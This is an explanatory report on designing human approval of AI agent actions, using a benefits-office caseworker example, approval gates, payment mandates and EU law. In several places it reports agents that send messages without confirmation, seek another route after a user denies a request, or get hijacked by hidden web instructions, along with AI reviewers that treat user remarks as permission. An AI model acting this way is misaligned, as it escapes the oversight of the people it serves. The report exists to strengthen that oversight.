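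Participants then considered six new tasks, including answering a hostile comment, dividing a donation between charities and screening job candidates. For each task, they chose an advisor to consult and an advisor to act on their behalf, and could decline either. They declined to consult an advisor in 12% of choices and to let one act for them in 38%. They also considered replies to five friends who wanted advice, knowing that they could edit a draft before sending it, and declined to have an advisor write the draft in 27% of choices.

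The comparison between consulting and acting is more reliable, because both roles used the same six tasks. The drafting role used different situations, so its place in the middle may partly reflect what the friends were asking about. All the choices were hypothetical, and participants chose an advisor without first seeing what it would do. They let an advisor act in 62% of choices, so most didn't object to delegation in principle.

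Another result supports the rule that agreeing with an analysis does not authorise anything further. When participants were only choosing whom to ask for advice, the most popular advisor, with 40% of choices, was the one that used their own values to argue for the opposite decision. It lost its lead when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. People may find an advisor's argument worth hearing without wanting that advisor to do other tasks for them.

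In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, for five tasks. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account. After each one, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
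|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without showing it first when they described what was confusing or risky about the task. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped in case the student wanted to add or remove something. Pochampally and colleagues call this kind of reaction delegation regret, in which the user regrets that the agent went further than they would have authorised, even if it did the work well.

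Most of this result comes from the email task, since the ratings for the other four are close together. Everybody did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. The students also rated it as the least successful task (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so some of the lost trust may come from disappointment with the email itself. The researchers suggest that people object more to actions that others can see and nobody can undo than to high stakes as such. The submission check fits that idea, because a mistake could have hurt the student's grade, but the agent only identified the file and the student submitted it. But with only one email task, the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of reaching a professor.

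Students also had smaller concerns about the agent's preparation. Eight of the 20 were surprised that it had saved their schedule as a file, although they had asked for a schedule. Several disliked that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the deadline. A drafts folder and a visible list of the records the assistant opened would address both concerns.

Park's and Pochampally's studies measure what people want but don't test whether a stop leads to better decisions. A caseworker might insist on a confirmation step and then click through it without reading.

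### The UK government's designs for planning before action

The British government has published sketches of an interface with similar boundaries. Its current assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions from official guidance (Hargrove, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The government is working towards agents that can act for people, beginning with help for jobseekers. *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems* (Downs) describes how the design team started by studying people who already act for others. Interviews with carers, advisers, teachers and charity workers led the team to conclude that an agent should separate planning from doing. At a cancer care centre, the researchers saw staff deliberately delay practical steps so that visitors had time to talk.

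Downs, in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, shows how this separation could look on a phone. One chat, titled "Clara's space", has a message that its conversations stay private and on the device. Another, titled "GOV.UK", has a message that the government will receive what the user writes. In a second set of screens, a user who is moving house discusses some tasks and then lets the agent add them to a plan. The user can preview or start the plan, and can change or pause it at any time. Before it starts, a notice lists the information that will go to the government, and the user swipes to confirm.

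The plan in the middle corresponds to the preparation stage, and each task in it can be opened. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs uses the example of transferring a Blue Badge, a parking permit for disabled people. The expanded task gives a description, the requirements, the consequences and the reason it is in the plan. If the caseworker's assistant did the same, opening "recover $640" would show that the claimant will receive a demand for money and that the office assumes he never reported the change. The caseworker could question that assumption before any notice was written.

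Two features would need to change for the benefits office. First, a single swipe starts the whole plan, which might combine a harmless change of address with something hard to undo, so the caseworker should confirm a demand for money separately. Second, the caseworker can't plan entirely off the record, as a member of the public can, because a claimant who appeals is owed an account of how the caseworker decided. The office can still mark the caseworker's early thinking as provisional and keep it apart from its official statements.

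*Actions, skills and modes* also sketches different modes for different situations. A person expecting a first child might get an exploratory mode that avoids premature commitment, while somebody planning for retirement might get a careful one with more checks and friction. This is a reasonable way to avoid treating every task alike. But if the model picked the mode, a mistake about the situation could also remove the checks, so fixed rules should determine which actions need confirmation. These are all design ideas, and the posts give no results from testing them with users.

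### When stages cost more than they save

Separate stages delay every action, including those that help people. If the assistant finds that the office has underpaid a claimant, he waits for his money until the caseworker has chosen, accepted and confirmed. Each stop also takes some of her attention, and a person who confirms a hundred harmless letters a day will probably read the next one less carefully. Some tasks are also hard to divide into stages. Pochampally and colleagues note that an agent may not be able to preview every step of a long task when later steps depend on earlier results.

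A rough calculation can help an office decide where a stop is worthwhile:

p × q × L > t

Stopping for a person to check a draft is worthwhile when pqL > t, where p is the share of drafts that are wrong, q is the chance that the person notices a mistake, L is the harm a mistake causes and t is the time the stop takes, with L and t both in minutes. Suppose the assistant tells claimants that their payslips have arrived. If 1% of these messages are wrong, staff would catch half of the mistakes, and each mistake would take ten minutes to sort out, then a stop saves an average of three seconds per message, so a 30-second check isn't worthwhile. For a demand for repayment, suppose 5% are wrong, staff would catch half, and the appeals, corrections and distress from a mistake are equivalent to ten hours. A stop then saves an average of 15 minutes, which easily justifies a five-minute check.

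The result depends heavily on q. If the draft sways staff so strongly that they catch only a tenth of the wrong demands, the same stop takes five minutes and saves three. That would be a reason to redesign the stop or find another safeguard, since most of the wrong demands would still go out. The office also has to include the claimant's losses in L, even though they don't appear in its own budget.

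Where stopping between stages isn't worthwhile, someone with authority can merge them by consenting in advance. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a consultancy's briefing on agents that deal with public services for citizens, describes a permission as covering what the agent may do, how much, and until when. The service adds its own limits, asks the person again before anything unusual or irreversible, and issues a receipt. An office can use the same terms for its own assistant. "Send routine letters" is too vague, because the assistant would decide which letters are routine. "Send the standard message when a payslip arrives, at most once per payslip, until 31 December" is specific enough for the software to check without using the model.

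| Action | How far to merge the stages |
|---|---|
| Confirm that a payslip has arrived | Merge all three; send a fixed text and list the messages for staff each day |
| Ask for a missing document | Merge recommendation and preparation; the caseworker confirms the letter |
| Pay a claimant money the office owes him | Merge all three below a set sum, if the calculation follows a fixed rule |
| Demand repayment | Keep all three separate |
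| Refer a claimant for suspected fraud | Keep all three separate, and draft nothing until a person has decided to refer |

Recommendation and preparation can reasonably merge when the action has only one sensible form, such as a request for a missing payslip. Preparation and commitment should merge only when the text or calculation is also predictable, a mistake is easy to correct, and nothing depends on what the caseworker knows. Small payments to claimants are borderline because recovering a mistaken payment can cause hardship, as the July case shows, but waiting for money also causes hardship. The cap should therefore be low.

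The list should be short, and any action that isn't on it should go through all three stages. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who face too many permission settings may allow everything or forbid everything. *When the Machine Starts to Act* adds that a system should refuse some actions even when a user asks for them. In the benefits office, closing a claim could be one of these.

Consent given in advance also becomes outdated. The supervisor who allowed automatic messages in January may not know that the office changed its model in May. Each permission should expire on a fixed date and whenever the model or the rules change. Before renewing it, staff should check a sample of the actions it covered. If a claimant reports that an automatic message thanked him for a payslip he never sent, the caseworker should be able to suspend the permission the same day.

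## Making approval a real decision

A demand for repayment goes out only after the caseworker confirms it at the approval gate. Her confirmation protects the claimant only if she knows exactly what she is approving and still has the attention to consider it.

### The steps of an approval gate

Suppose that the caseworker accepts the draft notice for $640 without remembering the phone call. The gate could then work like this:

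1. The software fixes the action. It stores the final text with the recipient, the sum and the sending date, and computes a hash of the whole package.
2. It works out what would change if the notice went out and shows her a preview. A program without a language model draws this screen, so the assistant can't word its own request.
3. It checks that she has the right to approve a demand of this size. If the office requires a supervisor for sums above $500, the request goes to the supervisor.
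4. The authorised person confirms the notice, rejects it or sends the case back to an earlier stage.
5. After a confirmation, the software stores an approval with the person's name, the hash, the time and an expiry time. The approval is good for one sending.
6. Just before sending, the software computes the hash again. It sends the notice only if the two hashes match and the approval is still unused and in date.

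If a colleague changes $640 to $460 after the approval, the hashes differ and somebody has to approve the notice again. Correcting a typo also requires a new approval, which is a nuisance, because the software can't reliably tell a harmless change from a harmful one. The risk also exists in other fields. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang showing that the action a user approves can differ from the action the software carries out.

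A hash of the notice alone would miss some important changes. If somebody adds the March call to the file an hour after the approval, the notice stays the same, so its hash still matches. The package should include the version number of the case file, so that any new entry cancels the approval. The expiry time gives some protection against changes that nobody enters in the file.

A rejection also has to remain in force when the agent tries another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. An agent that can't post the notice might try to email it, so the caseworker's refusal should cover the demand itself, however it is sent.

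### What the confirmation screen should show

For the July notice, the screen could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The claimant, by name, at his home address |
| Amount | $640, due within 30 days |
| Effect | He receives a demand for money, and a debt of $640 appears on his account |
| Reason in the notice | "You did not tell us that your wages had changed." Basis: a search of the benefit file that found no report |
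| Can the office undo it? | Partly. It can withdraw the notice, but he will have read it and may have paid |
| Not checked | Call log, post, front-desk notes |
| Approval expires | Today, 17:00 |

Many real prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and in 31 of them an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem by showing a command instead of its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. The equivalent in the benefits office would be a prompt reading "Run job 12 for case 4471?"

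Hossain and colleagues tested how much the extra detail helps. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request alone gives no sign of a problem.

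| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

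In the invoice example, the statement of the combined effect explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked to the supporting log entries and left the verdict to the reader. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The statement's own contribution is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, its plausible effect ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When violations depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the statement.

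The July notice has the same kind of problem as report.csv. It looks correct, but an earlier step mistakenly turned an empty search into a claim about the claimant. This is why the screen above puts the reason and its basis in the same row. Hossain and colleagues also recommend repeating the user's original restriction word for word. The office could similarly repeat what the caseworker wrote before she saw the advice. If she wrote "I think he phoned about this in spring", that line would appear again next to the demand.

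More detailed screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. If 20 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, moving from the least detailed screen to the most detailed would stop about six more unsafe requests and block about 57 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for a demand for money if a wrong refusal wastes only a few minutes.

None of these screens showed the agent's reasoning. The log contained events recorded by separate software, so the experiment doesn't test whether people should see a reasoning trace when deciding whether to approve an action. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", another model reviews risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions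 but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to allow an action by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. The reviewer did worse on a set of real unauthorised actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool-call results.

That set contained only 52 actions, and the reviewer is a model rather than a person. But people also agree with an assistant more often when they see its reasoning, so the trace should probably stay off the confirmation screen. A link to the trace summary is enough there, because the caseworker could already open the summary when she considered the recommendation.

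### Approval fatigue

Even a good screen loses its value if people see it too often, because after many similar requests they tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in its description of auto mode that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

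The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

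Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automatic review, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. If people miss 83% of dangerous commands early on, before they have had time to tire, fatigue is only part of the problem, and fewer prompts alone won't fix it.

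Some users avoid the prompts. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some of these users had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Letting users write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), only 26 of the 140 rules participants wrote settled a decision beforehand. The other 114 required the agent to ask at the time. In that group, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them at a prompt.

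### Telling careful review from careless review

A high approval rate can mean that the proposals are good or that nobody is checking them. Suppose two caseworkers each review 1,000 proposals, 40 of which are wrong, and both approve 97%. The first rejects 30 proposals, all of them wrong, and so catches 75% of the mistakes. The second rejects 30 at random, only about one of which is wrong, and so catches about 3%.

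A low approval rate is just as ambiguous. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more closely than single commands. That may be right, but a plan also has more parts that someone might want to change.

Review time can reveal the least careful approvals. A 200-word notice takes most people nearly a minute to read, so an approval after four seconds is good evidence that the caseworker didn't read it. A long review is weaker evidence of care, because she may have been on the phone. Edits show that she engaged with the text, but a lack of edits is weak evidence either way.

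The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that staff catch. The office puts a notice with a known mistake into the queue, and the software blocks it from going out even if the caseworker approves it. The mistakes should resemble real ones, such as a wrong sum or a claim that no record supports. If a caseworker catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, so the office should combine results from many staff before drawing conclusions.

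The office can't use planted errors to measure whether caseworkers use private knowledge, such as something they learned in a phone call, because it can't plant that knowledge. It can instead review successful appeals and count how often a staff member knew the decisive fact before the notice went out.

People may also supervise an agent in ways that approvals don't capture. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent before it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

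That is plausible, but an agent that runs without approvals also does more that someone might want to interrupt. Also, not every interruption is a safety check. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Supervising by interruption suits programming, where a user can often reverse a bad change. It works poorly for a repayment notice, which is sent too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

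### A rule for when to ask

The test for stops between stages also applies to prompts at a gate. Let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches it and c the cost of a review. A prompt reduces the expected loss from p × L to p × (1 − d) × L, so asking is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

At a gate, d also depends on how many other prompts the reviewer gets. Suppose the office sends five repayment demands and 95 routine messages a day. As before, 5% of the demands are unwanted and each unwanted demand causes losses equivalent to ten hours, while 1% of the messages are unwanted and each of those takes ten minutes to sort out. The table compares two policies, with invented values for d.

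| | Ask about demands only | Ask about everything |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 5 | 100 |
| Time spent on each | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Unwanted actions caught (d) | 50% | 10% |
| Loss prevented a day | 75 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Cost of review a day | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Net result | Saves 50 minutes | Wastes 34 minutes |

Over 100 working days, 25 of the 500 demands would be wrong. The caseworker would stop 12 or 13 of them under the first policy and two or three under the second, although both would require her confirmation for every demand. If d fell only as steeply as it did among Anthropic's testers, to about 15%, the 100 prompts would still take 50 minutes of work and prevent only 23 minutes of loss.

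An extra prompt therefore has a downside beyond the time it takes to answer. In this example, the 95 routine prompts reduce the loss prevented on demands by an hour a day, or about 38 seconds per prompt, while each routine prompt prevents less than a second of loss.

The value of p should come from measured errors. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should ask for confirmation during a task with several steps, with fewer confirmations as the agent becomes more accurate. Participants expected fewer confirmations for tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents sometimes failed at those tasks. In the paper's experiment, confirming at intermediate points took less total time than confirming only at the end, and saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early. This is another reason to have the caseworker check the facts before anyone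 drafts a notice.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and impact

Nobody can estimate these four quantities separately for every action, so offices need categories. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that first applies rules for blocking dangerous actions, then rules for allowing low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether somebody can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. In the rule above, both properties determine L, the loss that remains after somebody has reversed what they can.

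| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small impact | Save a draft: allow it and log it | Confirm that a payslip has arrived: allow fixed wording and check a sample |
| Large impact | Lower next month's benefit: ask, and delay the change so that staff can reverse it | Demand repayment: ask every time |

Only a small share of actions may need the strictest treatment. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. An office whose main work is sending letters would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

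Categories can be too broad. In the study of rules that users wrote themselves, three categories contained both actions that the task required and actions that went too far. Allowing such a category would let the unwanted actions through, and forbidding it would block useful ones. "Send a letter" would also be too broad in the benefits office, since it covers both a receipt and a demand for $640.

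Sorting by reversibility and impact also leaves out p and d. If a fixed formula determines a large payment, p may be too low to justify asking for approval. If the reviewer can't recognise the mistake, d is close to zero and asking her achieves almost nothing, however large the loss. The office then needs another safeguard, such as an automatic search of the call log.

Automatic reviewers can handle many of the prompts in between. In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. But anyone could tell from the text of those commands that they were dangerous, whereas nothing in the July notice reveals the phone call. Auto mode also misjudges consent. In an earlier Anthropic test, it let through 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company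 examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, criticises commercial agents for relying on AI checks as the only alternative to constant prompts, because users can't always control those checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews each item himself when the work affects other teams. The office could likewise let software check routine messages and reserve the caseworker's attention for demands.

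### Signed mandates in agent payments

When an AI agent buys something, the shop and the payment companies also need to know that the buyer approved it. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that gives them a signed approval to check. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the company is handing AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The alliance's working groups are building on AP2 and on a contribution from Mastercard.

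AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed approval a mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the payment companies check it. The protocol treats every AI agent as a potential attacker, because hidden instructions on a web page could hijack one. The buyer must therefore give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs without a language model.

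If the buyer is present, the purchase works like the approval gate for the notice:

1. The agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs a final checkout with the items and the price.
2. The trusted surface displays the purchase and the payment. The buyer approves them and proves her identity, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates, each of which contains a hash of the checkout.
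4. Before completing the sale, the merchant verifies that this hash matches the latest version of the checkout.

If the price rises from $199 to $219 after the buyer approves, the hash no longer matches and she has to approve the new checkout.

If the buyer will be absent, she approves a set of conditions instead of a purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The conditions can specify acceptable items and merchants, a price range, a total budget, and the frequency and timing of purchases. The agent chooses a purchase and signs for it with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the conditions. If they can't evaluate a condition, they can ask the buyer to approve the exact purchase. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task,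 and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour.

A valid signature is strong evidence that somebody with access to the signing key authorised the content and that nobody has changed it since. For an absent buyer, the two mandates together also let others verify that the purchase met her conditions. The signature doesn't prove that the buyer read or understood the screen, because someone who taps "approve" without reading produces the same kind of signature as someone who checks every line. AP2 makes the trusted surface responsible for obtaining "informed user consent", but has no test of whether the consent was informed.

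AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after obtaining the buyer's consent. In that case, the merchant relies on the company's assurance that she agreed. The specification treats verified mandates as evidence of what the buyer saw, but they are reliable evidence only if the trusted surface displayed the content correctly.

If a buyer is absent when the agent makes a purchase, her signature is even weaker evidence of what she wanted, because she never saw the purchase. If she allows two kinds of shoe at up to $100, the agent may choose the worse pair or a shop that takes no returns. AP2's standard conditions don't cover return terms, although developers can define new conditions. The protocol limits how bad the purchase can be, but the agent still chooses among the options it allows.

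The benefits office could use the same technique to prove that the caseworker approved a particular notice on 14 July. But unlike a buyer, who risks mostly her own money by approving carelessly, the caseworker risks the claimant's. To judge whether she considered his case, an appeal reviewer would need other evidence from the decision record, such as how long she spent on the notice, which records she opened and the reason she wrote down.

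## Legal duties and responsibility for the outcome

Where the office is located partly determines whether it must keep that evidence. In the European Union, its assistant would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. However, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the guidelines.

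Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system. A provider is one that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An office that built its own assistant on a commercial model could therefore be both.

### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The article does not mention reasoning traces, and it lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

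Article 26 requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, puts the same duty on providers. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period.

None of these articles requires the office to record a trace. But if its software automatically writes each trace to the log, the trace is arguably part of what the office must keep. An office that plans to delete traces after 30 days should check whether it must keep them longer before turning on such logging.

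Six months may also be too short a retention period when the decision is a demand for money. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should cover at least the time allowed for an appeal.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a demanding reading, since Article 12 refers only to "events". Even on this reading, the law would require a record of how the caseworker and the assistant worked together, not of the model's reasoning.

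### Oversight and awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

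Together these rules come close to requiring real authority, though neither article mentions time. A caseworker with one minute per case could argue that she lacks the "necessary support", but the office could reply that the wording doesn't set a minimum.

Awareness of an AI's limits is also a weak protection. Participants in the hiring experiment knew that the AI lacked the personality score, yet those who saw its reasoning still followed it more often than those who didn't. A banner warning that AI can make mistakes might satisfy the narrowest reading of Article 14 but change very little. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which supports a stricter reading, under which the provider would need evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

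Article 14 gives "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what can help people interpret output, and a trace could be one such tool. But the article doesn't require a trace, and a persuasive summary that opens by default could worsen automation bias. The provider designs the screen and the office sets the caseload, so neither can deal with that bias alone.

An organisation must also be able to prove that oversight took place. The privacy association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart is not enough. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what she is authorised to decide, what should make her intervene and who she can escalate a case to.

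### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Provision | What it requires | Reasoning trace required? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically | No | 2 December 2027 |
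| Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep logs for at least six months | No, but a trace in the automatic log may count | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | People can oversee the system effectively | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | No | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act |

The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and education. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules in the first three rows apply from 2 August 2028.

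If a system is in use before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits office could therefore use its present assistant for several more years without these duties, unless it redesigned the assistant first. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, and developers withdraw old models often enough that the office may face this question.

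Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113.

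The claimant may not be able to use this right yet. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. He could argue that the list in Annex III is enough to identify the systems covered. The office could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. It could also point out that the extra time for older systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86. The amendment doesn't settle the question, so a court may have to decide it.

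### When advice counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and the organisation must provide safeguards.

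The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *Case C‑634/21*, known as SCHUFA, makes it harder to argue that Article 22 doesn't cover the July notice on the grounds that a caseworker approved it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how the scoring worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

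The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to datenrecht.ch's summary of the judgment, the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

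The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have had the details needed to give her one.

In SCHUFA, one organisation scored people for another, so the case doesn't directly settle what happens when a caseworker approves advice from her own office's assistant. But the same reasoning suggests that a formal human step may not be enough. The European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) had already said as much, requiring that the person involved have the authority and competence to change the decision.

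If the caseworker approves 97% of recommendations, a claimant's lawyer could compare her with SCHUFA's customers. The approval rate alone wouldn't prove the comparison fair, but the office's best defence would be records showing that she rejected the recommendations that were wrong and recorded her reasons.

### Whether a trace would satisfy the duty to explain

When Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy.

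The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

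A raw trace fits this standard badly. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which is not concise. It may also omit something that influenced the answer, so the office can't assume that it describes the principles "actually applied". An explanation the assistant writes afterward would be shorter and easier to read, but even less reliable as an account of those principles.

Rerunning the case with changed data is closer to what the Court described. Using the earlier example of such a test, the office could write to the claimant:

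"The assistant compared your wages with your benefit file and found no report that your wages had changed. It did not search our phone log. When we later added a note of your call on 11 March and ran the case again, the assistant recommended asking for the money back in 3 of 30 runs, down from 27."

This explanation is short, it concerns his own data, and he can use it to contest the decision. The trace helped the office decide which fact to change. If the caseworker had made the decision herself, the office would also have to give her reasons, which the assistant can't supply.

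Article 86 matters most when the caseworker really decides for herself. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply then, but Article 86 does, because her decision is still based on the assistant's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

A stored trace may also fall under the claimant's general right to a copy of his personal data. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A conclusion in a trace that the claimant failed to report his wages is probably his personal data for the same reason. An office that keeps traces should therefore expect some claimants to ask for them.

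### Independent review in American medicine

In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its current approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. Software that supports clinicians' decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

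For the last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first to avoid overloading the reader.

A trace supplies only part of the information a doctor needs to judge a model's recommendation. It may show how the model applied a treatment guideline to a patient, but a doctor can't learn from one patient's trace how often the model is right or whether anyone tested it on similar patients. A missing blood test may show up in a trace, but software that compares the record with a list of required inputs would detect it more reliably.

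A doctor can use a trace to check whether the guidelines and the patient's data support the recommendation. This check works even if the trace is unfaithful, because she is judging the argument, but it doesn't show whether something else determined the advice. With traces like those in OpenAI's health test of GPT-6 Astra, a doctor could confirm every line without learning that the patient's opinion had affected the answer.

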